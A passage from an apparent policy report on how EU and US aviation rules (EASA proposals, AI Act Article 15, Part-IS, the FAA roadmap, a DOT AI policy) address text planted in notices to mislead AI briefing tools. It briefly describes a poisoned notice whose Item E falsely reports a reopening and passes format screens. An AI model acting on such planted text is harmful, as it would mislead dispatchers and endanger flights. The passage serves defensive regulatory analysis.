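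This scheme is poorly suited to planted text. A developer might limit a briefing tool to English notices with precise codes, but a notice with a false reopening in Item E satisfies both conditions. The domain would also need a rule about meaning, such as that Item E must not contradict the Q line, and the tool would need a reliable way to detect violations. The held-out attacks showed that this is hard for a pattern screen.

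EASA planned a second Notice of Proposed Amendment for 2026 to connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules, but it does not seem to have appeared by early September. The agency's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities does not list it among recent publications, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described EASA at that time as still moving toward requirements for each domain. An industry standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

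### The AI Act and information security

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes close to a legal rule on planted text. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must also withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. The article accepts backup and fail-safe plans as means of robustness, and a severity floor would fit that description well.

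The act was originally due to apply these requirements to a list of high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed that the requirements apply no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Operators should confirm these dates in the published amendment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that some other new rules under the act started to apply on 2 December 2026.

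These dates matter less for aviation because Article 108 of the act brings the high-risk requirements in through the EU's aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore meet the substance of Article 15 through EASA's requirements, on EASA's timetable. A tool that only briefs dispatchers doesn't clearly belong to any of the act's high-risk categories, so Article 15 might never apply to it.

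The EU's information-security rules for aviation, called Part-IS, have applied to airlines, maintenance organisations and air navigation providers since February 2026 under Regulation 2023/203. These organisations must assess and reduce information-security risks that could affect flight safety, detect incidents and report the serious ones. The rules apply whether or not a system contains AI, so an airline with a briefing tool has good reason to include poisoned notices in its risk assessment now. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking, lists Part-IS among the regulations the agency intends to amend.

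### The American approach

The FAA's roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems for flight, so a dispatcher's briefing tool is largely outside it. Like EASA, the FAA wants companies to gain experience with less critical functions first, and it gives low priority to systems that keep learning while in use. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. The roadmap discusses language models mainly as aids for testing software and checking certification documents, and warns that they may invent material.

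The roadmap lists run-time assurance as a research topic, although ASTM's standard for it dates from 2017. The FAA wants to know whether designers have built the monitor's model correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup. It also asks why a system that can guarantee safe performance should be the backup and not the primary. A drone that only hovers is safe but can't do its job, and a briefing made only from coded fields has the same drawback.

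The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, issued an AI policy dated 26 August. The policy covers AI that the department's staff use on its information systems, but not AI that regulated companies use or develop. It therefore excludes an airline's briefing tool, but could cover SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool, if SMART runs on those systems. The FAA would approve that use itself, because the policy authorizes the agency to approve its own AI projects.

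The policy requires oversight that "scales with frequency, persistence, and impact of use", and a qualified employee must review AI results that go into a final official document. It has nothing like a design assurance level. It still gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so staff can't tell from it exactly when their duties began.

The department's retention rule for generative AI could hinder an investigation. Prompts and outputs are destroyed automatically after seven days unless staff have moved them into an official record. A notice can stay in force for months, so if a sentence planted in one misled a tool during the notice's first week, the exchange showing how could be gone before anyone found the error.
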